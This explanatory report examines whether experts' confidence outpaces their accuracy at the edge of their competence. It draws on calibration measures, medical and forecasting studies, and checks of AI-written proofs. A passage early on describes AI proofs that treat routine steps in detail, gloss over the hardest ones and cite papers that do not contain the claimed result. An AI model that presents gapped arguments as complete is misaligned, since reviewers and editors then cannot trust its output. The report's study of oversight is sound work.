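# Expert overconfidence and the acceptance of wrong AI arguments

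## What calibration means, and the claim to be tested

Overconfidence is the tendency to be more confident in one's judgements than one's accuracy justifies. Psychologists have measured it for more than half a century, usually by asking people questions and comparing their confidence in their answers with the number they get right. It now also matters for experts who have to check medical opinions, engineering analyses and mathematical proofs written by large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who use such tools at work and found that their effort was shifting from doing tasks to overseeing them. Such oversight does little good if the expert cannot tell when an argument is beyond their ability to check.

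Suppose an editor asks a mathematician who referees probability papers to review a proof written by an AI system. The theorem is slightly harder than those she usually handles. The notation is consistent, the structure is clear, and she can follow every page, but one step near the middle rests on an argument she half remembers from graduate school. She has to accept or reject the proof, and she has no particular reason to think she is less reliable today than she was on last month's papers.

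The First Proof project, in which mathematicians set AI systems research problems with unpublished solutions, has produced real cases close to this one. OpenAI at first thought its model's proof of the second problem was likely correct, but changed its mind after the organisers published their commentary and other mathematicians analysed the proof (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). Scientific American described the bulk of that round's submissions as "very convincing nonsense". For the second round, the organisers recruited about thirty specialists to referee 39 AI solutions. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the referees kept finding solutions that treated the routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not contain the result. The referees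 caught these gaps, so the episode is not evidence that experts accept bad proofs. However, they worked under good conditions, with two or three people from the relevant field on each solution. A lone reviewer would have to check the same proofs without that help, and they would give her little detail on the hardest steps.

### Calibration, overconfidence and resolution

Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives the standard definition, which is that a person is calibrated if, over the long run, the proportion of statements that are true at each probability they assign equals that probability. Of the judgements someone holds with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. If only 70% are, the person is overconfident, and if 95% are, underconfident. One mistake at 70% confidence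 doesn't show that someone is miscalibrated, but if they assign 70% to 10,000 unrelated statements and only 25 are true, they clearly are.

Over a set of judgements, overconfidence is average confidence minus average accuracy. Resolution is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. A reviewer who says "70%" about every verdict and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so her confidence can't help an editor decide which of her verdicts to send to a second referee.

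The word "overconfidence" covers more than this gap. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that researchers had used it for three things that do not always occur together. Overestimation is thinking one's own score is higher than it is, as when a student believes she got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high, as when she believes she came top but half the class did better. Overprecision is giving estimates too narrow a range. When experimenters ask people for ranges that they are 90% sure contain quantities such as the length of the Nile, fewer than half of the ranges contain the true value.

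A reviewer can show one kind of overconfidence without another. Moore and Healy had 82 students take 18 short trivia quizzes and found that on the hard ones the students overestimated their own scores but also believed they had done worse than other people. We can't tell from these quizzes whether experts behave similarly. If they do, a specialist might agree that a colleague would judge a hard argument better and still trust her own verdict too much. Most experiments, and most schemes for recording a reviewer's confidence, use ratings of how sure the person is of each answer. Moore and Healy point out that this method cannot distinguish overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure that one got an item right is both at once. This does little harm when checking AI arguments, since an editor acts on the verdict and the confidence attached to it, whatever the source of that confidence.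 It matters more when someone compares studies that measured different things under the same name.

Suppose a reviewer judges ten routine arguments, each time with 90% confidence that her verdict is right, and gets nine right. She then judges ten hard ones with 80% confidence and gets five right. Her overconfidence, which is her confidence minus her accuracy, is zero on the routine batch (90 minus 90) and 30 points on the hard batch (80 minus 50). She lowered her confidence by 10 points on the harder work, but her accuracy fell by 40.

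The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, combines confidence and accuracy in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that a judgement is right and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the judgement was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. (Some authors also add the square for the opposite outcome, which doubles the figures for yes-or-no questions.) On the routine batch, the nine correct verdicts contribute 0.01 each and the one error contributes 0.81, for a total of 0.90 over ten judgements and a score of 0.09. On the hard batch, the five correct verdicts contribute 0.04 each and the five errors 0.64 each, for a total of 3.4 and a score of 0.34. The score over all twenty judgements is 0.215.

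Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, showed how to split such a score into parts. In the version that Lichtenstein and colleagues give for a single response per item, with the judgements sorted into groups that share the same stated confidence,

Brier score = c(1 − c) + calibration term − resolution term

where c is the overall proportion correct. The calibration term is the average squared distance between the confidence stated in a group and the proportion correct in that group. The resolution term is the average squared distance between each group's proportion correct and c. Both averages weight a group by its size.

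The reviewer got 14 of 20 right, so c is 0.7 and c(1 − c) is 0.21. Her calibration gap is 0 on the routine batch and 0.3 on the hard one, so the average squared gap is 0.045. Her accuracy on each batch, 0.9 and 0.5, is 0.2 from the overall 0.7, so the resolution term is 0.2² = 0.04. Combining the terms gives 0.21 + 0.045 − 0.04 = 0.215, as before.

The split becomes useful when one changes her confidence and leaves her verdicts alone:

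| Stated confidence | Calibration term | Resolution term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on routine, 80% on hard | 0.045 | 0.04 | 0.215 |
| 90% on everything | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% on routine, 50% on hard | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

A reviewer who says 90% every time has a slightly smaller calibration error than one who drops to 80% on hard cases, but a clearly worse score. A good calibration figure over a mixed caseload can therefore hide poor judgment on the hard cases. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, note that statistical correction after the fact can always fix poor calibration but cannot improve resolution. Anyone with the record of the reviewer who drops to 80% could read her "80%" as "50%", which would move her from the first row to the last. No such correction would work for the reviewer in the middle row, because she is equally confident about the arguments she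 judges well and the ones she judges no better than chance.

The calibration term squares the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it is the same for a reviewer who is 30 points overconfident as for one who is 30 points underconfident. Lichtenstein and colleagues complained that none of the measures of their day distinguished the two. Twenty judgements are also far too few to measure calibration. If a reviewer gets nine out of ten right, the usual 95% interval for their true accuracy runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Few people who check arguments for a living have a long enough record to narrow that range.

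### The edge of competence, and two kinds of confidence

The hard batch in the example represents the edge of competence, meaning questions on which an expert's accuracy is well below its usual level but the expert still feels qualified to judge. The second condition matters as much as the first. A dermatologist asked about bridge design will decline to answer, so her ignorance does no harm.

Experts reach the edge of their competence in three ways. The first is a hard case inside their field, such as a scan showing two overlapping diseases to a radiologist who reads scans all day. The second is a prediction that is rarely checked. An engineer who estimates that a seal will fail once in 10,000 uses may retire before learning whether she was right, so her usual accuracy doesn't show, even to her, how far to trust the estimate. The third is a question just outside their field, where they know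 the vocabulary but lack the training. One example is the stochastic equation in the second First Proof round. Its authors said that solving it took the right mix of people, some with the idea for the proof about long-run behaviour and others who knew how to prove the technical estimates it needed. A referee from either group could find the whole proof familiar but be competent to judge only about half of it.

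People with the same job title also differ in where their expertise ends. The contributors of another problem in that round needed several days to find their example, and a referee said that someone who knew two particular lines of recent work could have found it in a few hours.

An expert who reads an AI argument relies on two kinds of confidence: confidence in their answer, which is how sure they are of their own view before seeing the argument, and confidence in their checking, which is how sure they are that they would notice if the argument were wrong. An expert can have one without the other. A probabilist may have no opinion on whether a theorem is true and still trust herself to find a broken step in the proof, while a physician may be certain of a diagnosis but unable to fault a pharmacological argument against it. The two also protect against error differently. A firm prior answer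 makes a wrong conclusion look suspicious before the expert has found any flaw in the reasoning, whereas checking protects the expert only if they find the flaw.

Lee and colleagues asked respondents, for each of 936 real tasks, how confident they were in doing the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the AI's output. According to the summary in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026), people reported more critical thinking when they were more confident in themselves, on either measure, and less when they were more confident in the AI. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023) cites a related chess experiment in which only players' confidence in themselves predicted how much they relied on the AI, though that AI recommended moves and did not write arguments. None of this shows whether people's confidence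 in their checking is deserved. The survey recorded how much critical thinking people believed they had done, but did not score their judgments of the AI's output.

### The claim in four links

The worry about experts and AI arguments is a chain of separate claims:

1. At the edge of competence, an expert's confidence in their answer falls more slowly than their accuracy does.
2. The same is true of confidence in one's checking: experts go on believing that they would notice a wrong argument after their ability to notice one has declined.
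3. A fluent argument, meaning one that is easy to read and follow, raises an expert's confidence without raising their accuracy.
4. Wrong acceptance, meaning agreement with an AI argument that is incorrect, is therefore most frequent at the edge.

Each can fail while the others hold.

The claim about answers has the most research behind it, under the name of the hard-easy effect, and Moore and Healy explain it without appealing to vanity. People have an imprecise sense of how well they have done, so they sensibly settle on a figure between that sense and what they expected beforehand. A reviewer who expects to get nine in ten right, but feels she got about five in ten right on a hard batch, may reasonably settle on seven, which is 20 points too high if her feeling was accurate. In Moore and Healy's hard quizzes, students scored 0.71 out of 10 on average and believed they had scored 1.50.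 On the easy ones, they scored 8.86 and believed they had scored 8.64. The explanation doesn't establish how large the gap between confidence and accuracy is in experts. Someone with a precise sense of their own performance would have almost no gap, and long practice might produce such a sense.

The choice of questions can also inflate the gap. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 90 undergraduates answered thirty two-option questions with 47% accuracy, slightly below guessing, and 64.3% average confidence. But the researchers had designed the questions so that people would do badly, and Lichtenstein and colleagues had already warned that nobody can be well calibrated when enough of the questions are misleading.

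It is much less clear whether the pattern carries over to checking. Verifying a proof is often easier than finding one, and an expert who could never have produced an argument may still judge it reliably. In that case, experts could check arguments accurately even on problems too hard for them to answer accurately, and high confidence in their checking would be justified. But a reviewer who misses an error usually learns of it only if someone else finds it, so she gets even less feedback to correct her confidence than someone who gives answers. This is a reason to expect overconfidence in checking, but only measurement can show whether it occurs.

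Fluency might help reviewers. Gaps are easier to see in a clearly written argument, and a reviewer who understands it quickly has more time for the difficult step. If her accuracy rises along with her confidence, there is no problem. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a conceptual paper, describes the opposite possibility: self-confidence can prompt people to scrutinise AI output, but it becomes a problem when it comes from the output's fluency rather than from feedback on their own competence.

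Even if the other claims are all true, wrong acceptance might peak somewhere other than the edge of an expert's field. Experts may accept more bad arguments in routine work, where they hardly read them, or far outside their field, where they don't know enough to object. The number of wrong acceptances also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the second First Proof round, the systems did best on problems that resembled published results, and an AI system's weak areas may not coincide with a given expert's. The share of wrong arguments that an expert accepts therefore has to be distinguished from the number accepted in a month's work. At the edge, the share can rise while the number falls, if the AI is reliable there.

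Calibration scores cannot show how often experts accept wrong arguments, because they treat accepting a wrong argument and rejecting a good one as the same mistake. Suppose that six of the ten hard arguments in the worked example were wrong. The reviewer's five mistaken verdicts could mean that she accepted five of the six wrong arguments and all four good ones, or that she accepted one wrong argument and rejected all four good ones. Her overconfidence is 30 points and her Brier score 0.34 in both cases, but she accepted 83% of the wrong arguments in the first and 17% in the second. To test the fourth link, experimenters have to give experts arguments that the experimenters know are wrong, at several levels of difficulty, and count how many the experts accept at each level.

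## Hard cases inside the expert's own field: evidence from medicine

Medical diagnosis is a good place to test whether confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder, because researchers can write up cases whose diagnosis they know and count how many doctors get it right. Meyer and colleagues (2013) did this with 118 general internists from across the United States, recruited through an online community of physicians. Each internist diagnosed two easier and two harder cases. The information arrived in stages, much as it would in a clinic: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results, and then definitive test results. After each stage, the internists listed one to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence in them from 0 to 10.

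The doctors got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. If a rating of 6.4 means "64% sure", they were overconfident by about 17 points on the easier cases and 58 points on the harder ones. Before showing the definitive result, Meyer and colleagues also asked what further help each doctor wanted, such as more tests, a second opinion or reference material. The more confident doctors asked for fewer tests. Doctors wanted reference material more often on the harder cases, which suggests they noticed some of the difficulty even though they barely lowered their ratings.

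The 5.8% comes from only two cases, and a case that 94% of internists miss can't be typical of their work. Other researchers have found the same pattern with less extreme cases. Ali, Zahra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, gave 252 people seven cases of mouth and face disease, each with a short history, a photograph and five diagnoses to choose from. About 72% of the participants were dental students in their fourth or fifth year, and the rest were qualified dentists. Only one of the cases was oral cancer; 62.7% recognised it, and average confidence in that case was 6.7 out of 10. Participants did best on hairy tongue, a harmless condition, and worst on facial nerve palsy, which paralyses one side of the face. Some of those who missed the palsy had named the right condition on the wrong side.

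Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, showed 61 final-year medical students in Brazil twelve photographs of skin lesions as part of a trial of a reflection exercise. The researchers then split the photographs into the six the students diagnosed best and the six they diagnosed worst. *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies* reports the share of physiotherapists who chose each diagnosis for three virtual patients with back pain. Whichever diagnosis was correct, the share who got it right can't be higher than the share who chose the most popular one.

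| Study | Accuracy, easier | Confidence, easier | Accuracy, harder | Confidence, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues (two cases of each kind) | 55.3% | 7.2 out of 10 | 5.8% | 6.4 out of 10 |
| Ali and colleagues (hairy tongue, facial palsy) | 69.8% | 7.2 out of 10 | 34.9% | 6.3 out of 10 |
| Costa Filho and colleagues (six photographs of each kind) | 69.1% | 67.7% | 19.9% | 55.9% |
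| *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty* (one case of each kind) | at most 94.5% | 75.7 out of 100 | at most 41.7% | 62.6 out of 100 |

If we read the ratings as percentages and assume the physiotherapists' most popular answers were correct, accuracy fell about six times as far as confidence among the internists and about four times as far in the other three groups. On the easier cases, the internists were already overconfident, the Brazilian students' confidence almost exactly matched their accuracy, and the physiotherapists were underconfident.

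### Whether doctors can tell their right diagnoses from their wrong ones

Averages like these don't measure resolution, on which the evidence is more mixed. In the dental study, Ali and colleagues found that each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.265, after allowing for the case and for who was answering. Three extra points would raise a 50% chance of being right to about 67%. However, the participants were less confident about a case of shingles (6.1), which 53.6% got right, than about the facial palsy, which nearly two-thirds got wrong.

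Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, asked 117 internal medicine residents at two Dutch hospitals and one American one to diagnose eight written cases. The residents were about 12 percentage points more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their incorrect ones, so they had some sense of when they might be wrong. But they made little use of it in deciding whether to consult extra resources, which they wanted to do on 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant.

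Staal and colleagues also compared residents with one another and found that a resident's average confidence barely predicted their average accuracy (R² = 0.03, meaning one accounted for 3% of the variation in the other). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because eight cases are too few to measure a resident's accuracy well. A resident who is right half the time in the long run will often score three or five out of eight, and sometimes two or six. That much noise would hide a moderate relationship.

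Two studies of specialist problems differ on how well confidence tracks accuracy. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* reports a median confidence of 8 out of 10 both on the 60 cases that physicians solved and on the 51 that they did not. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a European study of melanoma on the face, reports a strong association between confidence and accuracy, but the practical gain was modest, and it was smallest in the hardest of the study's three settings. In that setting, where clinicians had to choose among the widest mix of lesions, overall accuracy was 48.7%, and clinicians who felt mildly or very confident were right 52.8% of the time. In the easiest setting, the figures were 71.2% and 78.1%.

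Cucchetti, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *The Perceived Ability of Gastroenterologists, Hepatologists and Surgeons*, tested the calibration of 278 specialists, most of them in liver and digestive disease, and warned that their self-confidence could lead to medical errors. But the test consisted of fifty statements about general knowledge rather than medicine, one of them about whether the Euphrates runs through Baghdad, and the specialists estimated how likely each was to be true. According to the paper, they gave unlikely statements too high a probability and likely ones too low a probability. This is mostly underconfidence, since their estimates were too close to the middle of the scale. Only about a fifth of the doctors whom the researchers emailed took the test, and the results don't show how the same specialists would judge a difficult liver case.

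*Confidence and certainty in medical diagnoses within acute healthcare* (Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, 2026) reviewed 77 studies of diagnostic confidence, 33 of which analysed calibration. The review found little sign that doctors at any level of experience were well calibrated. Some studies reported underconfidence, especially among trainees, while overconfidence was most common on complex cases. A few studies suggested that experienced clinicians are better at recognising a complex case and lowering their confidence to match. The review also found that extra information about a patient could raise clinicians' confidence even when it had no diagnostic value.

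Most of the 77 studies used written cases, so the figures may not carry over to the ward. One study found that nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper. Reading a written argument at a desk is arguably more like working through a paper case than treating patients on a ward is. The reviewers did not assess the quality of the studies.

### The hard-easy effect and the case that it is an artefact

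The table shows the hard-easy effect, which can also include underconfidence on easy questions. Since the early 1990s, critics have argued that much of this effect would appear even if nobody tended to overrate themselves. Their three main arguments concern random error, the choice of questions and the scales on which people rate their confidence.

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu made the argument from random error in 1994. It relies on regression to the mean, in which an extreme value on one measure tends to go with a less extreme value on another when the two are imperfectly related. Suppose a reviewer is right about 90% of routine arguments and 50% of hard ones, and sees equal numbers of each. One time in four, she mistakes a hard argument for a routine one or the reverse. She states 90% confidence when an argument looks routine and 50% when it looks hard.

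She rates her confidence at 50% on three-quarters of the hard arguments and at 90% on the rest, so her average confidence on them is 60% and she is 10 points overconfident. On the routine arguments her average confidence is 80% and she is 10 points underconfident. Her confidence and accuracy over the whole caseload are both 70%. A researcher who sorted her verdicts by difficulty would therefore find a clear hard-easy effect, even though she has no overall bias.

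Learning from her record may not fix this. When she says 90% she is right 80% of the time, and when she says 50% she is right 60% of the time, assuming that her accuracy depends on how hard an argument is and not on how hard it looks. Suppose she therefore switches to saying 80% and 60%.

| What the reviewer says | Average confidence, routine (90% right) | Average confidence, hard (50% right) | Calibration over all arguments |
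|---|---|---|---|
| 90% if it looks routine, 50% if it looks hard | 80% | 60% | 10 points off at each rating |
| 80% if it looks routine, 60% if it looks hard | 75% | 65% | perfect |

She is now perfectly calibrated overall, but her overconfidence on hard arguments has grown from 10 points to 15. Nobody who sometimes mistakes a hard case for a routine one can avoid this. To be well calibrated overall, she has to hedge in the way Moore and Healy describe, and the resulting average is too high for the hard cases.

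Lichtenstein and colleagues had already warned about misleading questions, and in 1991 Gigerenzer and colleagues explained why people get them wrong with confidence. People judge by cues that usually work, and they may have a good idea of how often the cues work, but a researcher can pick questions on which the cues fail. The psychologist David Dunning gave two such questions in a 2025 talk, which appears in Dunning and Patton (2026), *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?*. When asked in which American season the earth is closest to the sun, people are about 80% sure of their answer, but only 15% correctly say winter. When asked where Africa lies relative to the equator, they are about 65% sure, but only 24% correctly say that most of it is in the Northern Hemisphere. Random guessing among the four options would do at least as well on both questions. These results show that confident people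 can be badly wrong, but they are little evidence of how often this happens.

The same doubt applies to the medical cases. Doctors don't normally misdiagnose 94% of their patients, and an internist whose confidence suits her usual patients would look very overconfident on two cases that hard. Costa Filho and colleagues also adjusted their set after a pilot, dropping one photograph that nobody had diagnosed correctly and another that everybody had.

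Juslin, Winman and Olsson argued in 2000 that the confidence scale itself can distort measures of overconfidence. On a two-option question the scale usually runs from 50% to 100%, because anyone who is less than 50% sure of an answer should switch to the other one. If only 35% of people get such a question right, the group will measure as at least 15 points overconfident, whatever confidence its members report. Near the top, the scale pushes results toward underconfidence, because a person who is nearly certain can err downwards but has little room to err upwards.

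This matters less for the medical studies, whose scales started at 0 or 1. But a confidence rating out of ten isn't clearly a probability. Participants in the dental study had an average rating of 6.7 and an average accuracy of 57% over all seven cases. Dividing the rating by ten makes them overconfident by 10 percentage points, but treating 1, the bottom of the scale, as zero confidence reduces the gap to 6 points.

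Regression to the mean makes people look overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others, but it can't produce a gap between average confidence and average accuracy over the whole set. In the dental study that gap is small, so random error and a few awkward cases might account for most of the result. Regression can't explain the larger gap among the internists studied by Meyer and colleagues, whose accuracy averaged about 31% and confidence about 68% across the easier and harder cases. That gap could reflect real overconfidence or the choice of cases, and four cases are too few to tell which.

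Another concern is that Costa Filho and colleagues used the Brazilian students' answers both to decide which photographs were hard and to calculate overconfidence on them. A photograph on which the students were unlucky would count as hard and also add to their overconfidence. But with 61 students, luck would typically change accuracy on one photograph by about 6 points, much less than the 49-point difference between the two halves of the set.

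### The same objection to the Dunning-Kruger effect

The Dunning-Kruger effect, which Justin Kruger and David Dunning described in 1999, is the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate how well they do because they lack the knowledge to notice their mistakes. Dunning and Patton give a medical example in which trainees with Ds and Fs on an obstetrics exam thought they had earned a B or B minus, while the best trainees slightly underestimated their marks. Regression to the mean would produce much the same pattern. If every trainee guessed B, those with the lowest marks would overestimate themselves and those with the highest would underestimate themselves, even if low skill had no effect on self-assessment. Dunning replies that statisticians know how to correct for this and that other researchers have examined the effect with such corrections. But *The Dunning–Kruger effect does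 not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* avoids the problem by comparing people's confidence on each item of a knowledge test, and reports that the poorer performers were not overconfident. They were unsure of nearly everything, including what they had got right. A researcher interviewed in Nautilus' *A Little Bit of Science Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing* found that people with intermediate knowledge were the most likely to give a wrong answer when they could have said "don't know". A specialist at the edge of her competence is probably more like these people than like a beginner.

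### What the dispute leaves for a reviewer

If the hard-easy effect is largely an artefact, there is less bias to train away than the raw figures suggest. The reviewer in the example is not vain, and perfect calibration made her overconfidence on hard arguments worse. But she still makes confident mistakes. Of every 100 hard arguments, 25 look routine to her, and she misjudges about 12 of those. Of every 100 routine arguments, 75 look routine to her, and she misjudges about 7. Hard arguments therefore account for more than half of her high-confidence mistakes, whether she puts that confidence at 90% or 80%.

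Her calibration also depends on the mix of arguments she receives. If her editor starts sending her only hard ones, she will be right half the time when she says 80%, although she hasn't changed. The editor couldn't predict this from her record on the old mix. An editor who keeps routine submissions in house and sends out the difficult ones would cause this shift without meaning to.

The point about unrepresentative questions is less reassuring for a reviewer than for a psychologist. In a laboratory, questions on which the usual cues fail are a sampling flaw. A reviewer will meet some of them in her work, because the usual signs of quality are misleading when an argument is carefully written but wrong. How common such arguments are in AI output depends on the system and the task.

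It would help if the reviewer could better tell which arguments are hard. If she mistook hard arguments for routine ones 10% of the time instead of 25%, her confident mistakes on hard arguments would fall from about 12 in 100 to 5, even if her accuracy on them stayed at 50%. She would make just as many mistakes in total, but she would say she was unsure about more of them, and the editor could get a second opinion.

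### Whether experts know what they do not know

Most of the evidence so far compares the same people on different cases. Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, instead tested whether experts have a better sense of their limits than nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. According to *‘Trust Me, I'm an Expert’* (Dinerstein, 2024), a physician's account of the study, they picked experts by title or degree, found nonexperts through online services, and asked both groups questions from the field and how sure they were of each answer. One climate question was whether the global average air temperature has risen by about 3.1 °C in the past 100 years. A statistics question was whether a p-value of 0.03 means that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true. Both statements are false, and even people who use p-values in their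 work often misread them this way.

The experts knew more, were less overconfident overall, and were more confident in their correct answers than nonexperts were in theirs. But when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as the nonexperts, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as poorly. *The Overconfidence Game*, a summary by the study's funder, the John Templeton Foundation, attributes the experts' lower overconfidence to their having more right answers. According to Dinerstein, after Han and Dunning adjusted for question difficulty, the experts were no longer better calibrated and were more overconfident than the public. Defining expertise by years of experience instead of titles made no difference.

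High confidence in wrong answers does not prove bias. An expert who is 90% sure of every answer and right 90% of the time is not overconfident, and neither is a layperson who is 60% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time. Yet out of 100 questions, the expert makes 10 mistakes with 90% confidence, while the layperson makes 40 with 60% confidence. We should therefore expect good experts to be surer of their mistakes than other people are, unless they can also tell which of their answers are likely to be wrong. Han and Dunning's finding of low resolution is more worrying, because it means that experts lack much of this ability.

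The p-value question shows how this could matter when an expert reviews an AI argument. A psychologist who confidently holds the common misreading wouldn't stop to check a sentence that relied on it. Reading the argument more closely wouldn't help her, because the error matches what she believes. A layperson who was only half sure what a p-value is might look it up.

These results all concern people's confidence in their own answers. Some evidence suggests that expertise is more useful for rejecting false claims. Dunning and Patton describe research in which one group judged scientific statements and another judged their opposites, for example that pure alcohol has more calories than fat and that fat has more than pure alcohol. Since one statement in each pair is false, the shares of people who call each one true should average 50%. The average was well above that, so people lean towards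 believing what they read. People who knew more science were somewhat better at recognising true statements, but their main advantage was in rejecting false ones. That is encouraging for expert reviewers, although a one-line claim is much easier to check than a proof or medical opinion with a faulty step.

In an earlier part of their experiment, Staal and colleagues gave the residents cases with a diagnosis already attached and asked how likely it was to be correct. This is much closer to a reviewer's job than making a diagnosis from scratch. But every diagnosis they supplied was right, because the purpose was to influence how the residents judged later cases, so this part of the experiment couldn't measure how often they would accept a wrong one. Experiments that gave doctors wrong advice from an AI system can measure how often doctors accept it.

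## Predictions that are rarely checked: forecasting and engineering

A doctor who misses a diagnosis often finds out, because the patient comes back or a later test reveals the mistake. Other experts make judgements whose outcomes take years to arrive, or that nobody compares with what happened. Without timely feedback, their confidence can end up far from their accuracy.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when experience produces judgement worth trusting. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose intuitions were remarkably good. They agreed on two conditions. The situation must offer cues that reliably indicate what is going on or what will happen next, which they call high validity, and the expert must be able to learn those cues through long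 practice and quick, clear feedback. A fire commander's sense that a building is about to collapse can meet both conditions, but a trader's sense that a share will rise meets neither, because if public information predicted the price, the price would already reflect it.

People can feel confident when neither condition holds. Kahneman and Klein think confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, so weak and repetitive evidence can make someone very sure. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt certain he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as certain about the next candidate.

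Professionals are also often skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and they think it is the rule. An intelligence analyst may get plenty of feedback on her short-term judgements, and much of it may be good. The feedback on her long-term judgements is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", so the confidence she earned on one task can carry over to another where she has little skill. Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who correctly predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue without washing his hands, so he was spreading the disease himself.

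### Weather forecasters

Someone who predicts tomorrow's high temperature learns the answer tomorrow and then tries again. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, tested four forecasters at the Denver weather office. They averaged 26 years of experience, according to the fuller account in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974). Two of them chose ranges that they thought had a 50% and a 75% chance of containing the temperature. The other two used ranges fixed at 5 and 9 degrees Fahrenheit wide and stated how likely each was to contain the temperature.

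| Kind of range | Number of forecasts | Stated chance | How often the range held the temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster chose the width | 132 | 50% | 45% |
| Forecaster chose the width | 132 | 75% | 73% |
| Fixed at 5 degrees | 122 | 60% on average | 46% |
| Fixed at 9 degrees | 122 | 80% on average | 66% |

The forecasters who chose their own widths were almost perfectly calibrated. The other two were overconfident by 14 percentage points at both widths, about three times the expected sampling error for 122 forecasts. They were still more accurate when they were more confident, with an average error of 4.8 degrees when they gave the narrower range a 40% chance and 3.3 degrees when they gave it 70%. Because different people used the two methods, we can't tell whether the method or the forecasters caused the difference. If it was the method, then decades of daily feedback did not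 keep experienced forecasters calibrated when they were asked the question differently.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the benefit of feedback can be narrow. Since 1965 the US weather service had published a probability of rain, which officially refers to rain at any one point in the forecast area. The service checks it against a single rain gauge. Murphy and Winkler asked 14 forecasters in St Louis for the chance of rain at each of five gauges and anywhere in the area. The chance for the area can't be lower than the chance at any point in it, but on 59 of 770 occasions the forecasters gave the area a lower chance than one of the gauges. On another 685 they gave the area the same chance as the gauge they thought most likely to get rain, which is right only if rain anywhere in the area is certain to reach that gauge. Their other figures were very consistent with one another.

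A plausible explanation is that the forecasters had years of practice with the first kind of probability and almost none with the second. Murphy and Winkler traced the trouble to the area forecasts but did not test why it arose. They later concluded, in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities for rain and temperature. Kahneman and Klein note that hail is harder for forecasters.

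### Political forecasts and the long range

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of experts who don't get this kind of feedback, and reported the results in his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. In a 2007 public talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, he put the totals at 284 experts and 28,000 forecasts, or about a hundred forecasts per expert. The experts typically had a doctorate and about twelve years' experience, according to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book. Each question offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground at the next election, keeping its position or strengthening it. The experts divided ten points among the three according to how likely they thought each one was.

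Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which is close to what this report calls resolution. He compared them with an imaginary chimp that always gives each of three outcomes a one-in-three chance. The chimp is perfectly calibrated on any set of questions, because exactly one of the three outcomes always happens, but it has no resolution. Collins reports that the experts barely beat it. On a score that combines calibration and discrimination, this means that the experts' miscalibration cancelled nearly all of what they gained by telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

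Tetlock's experts did much better than Berkeley undergraduates, so the common summary of the book, that experts are useless, is too strong. The group that matched the experts consisted of other professionals forecasting outside their own specialty, not the untrained newspaper readers that Kahneman and Klein describe. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter summary, *Expert Political Judgment*, calls that group dilettantes but notes that they were still sophisticated. Collins also repeats the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the questions were hard and offered only sensible options, which made the chimp's random guesses look better, since nobody could lose marks by predicting a million per cent growth. The experts also had no serious stake in their answers. It is harder to excuse their doing worse than simple rules that projected the recent past forwards, and much worse than proper statistical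 models.

Expertise raised forecasters' confidence more than their accuracy. The better forecasters differed from the worse in their style of thinking, not in their years of experience or whether they were forecasting on their own subject. Tetlock called the two styles "hedgehogs" and "foxes", after Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and extend it to everything, while foxes know many small things, distrust grand theories and tolerate contradictions. Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination.

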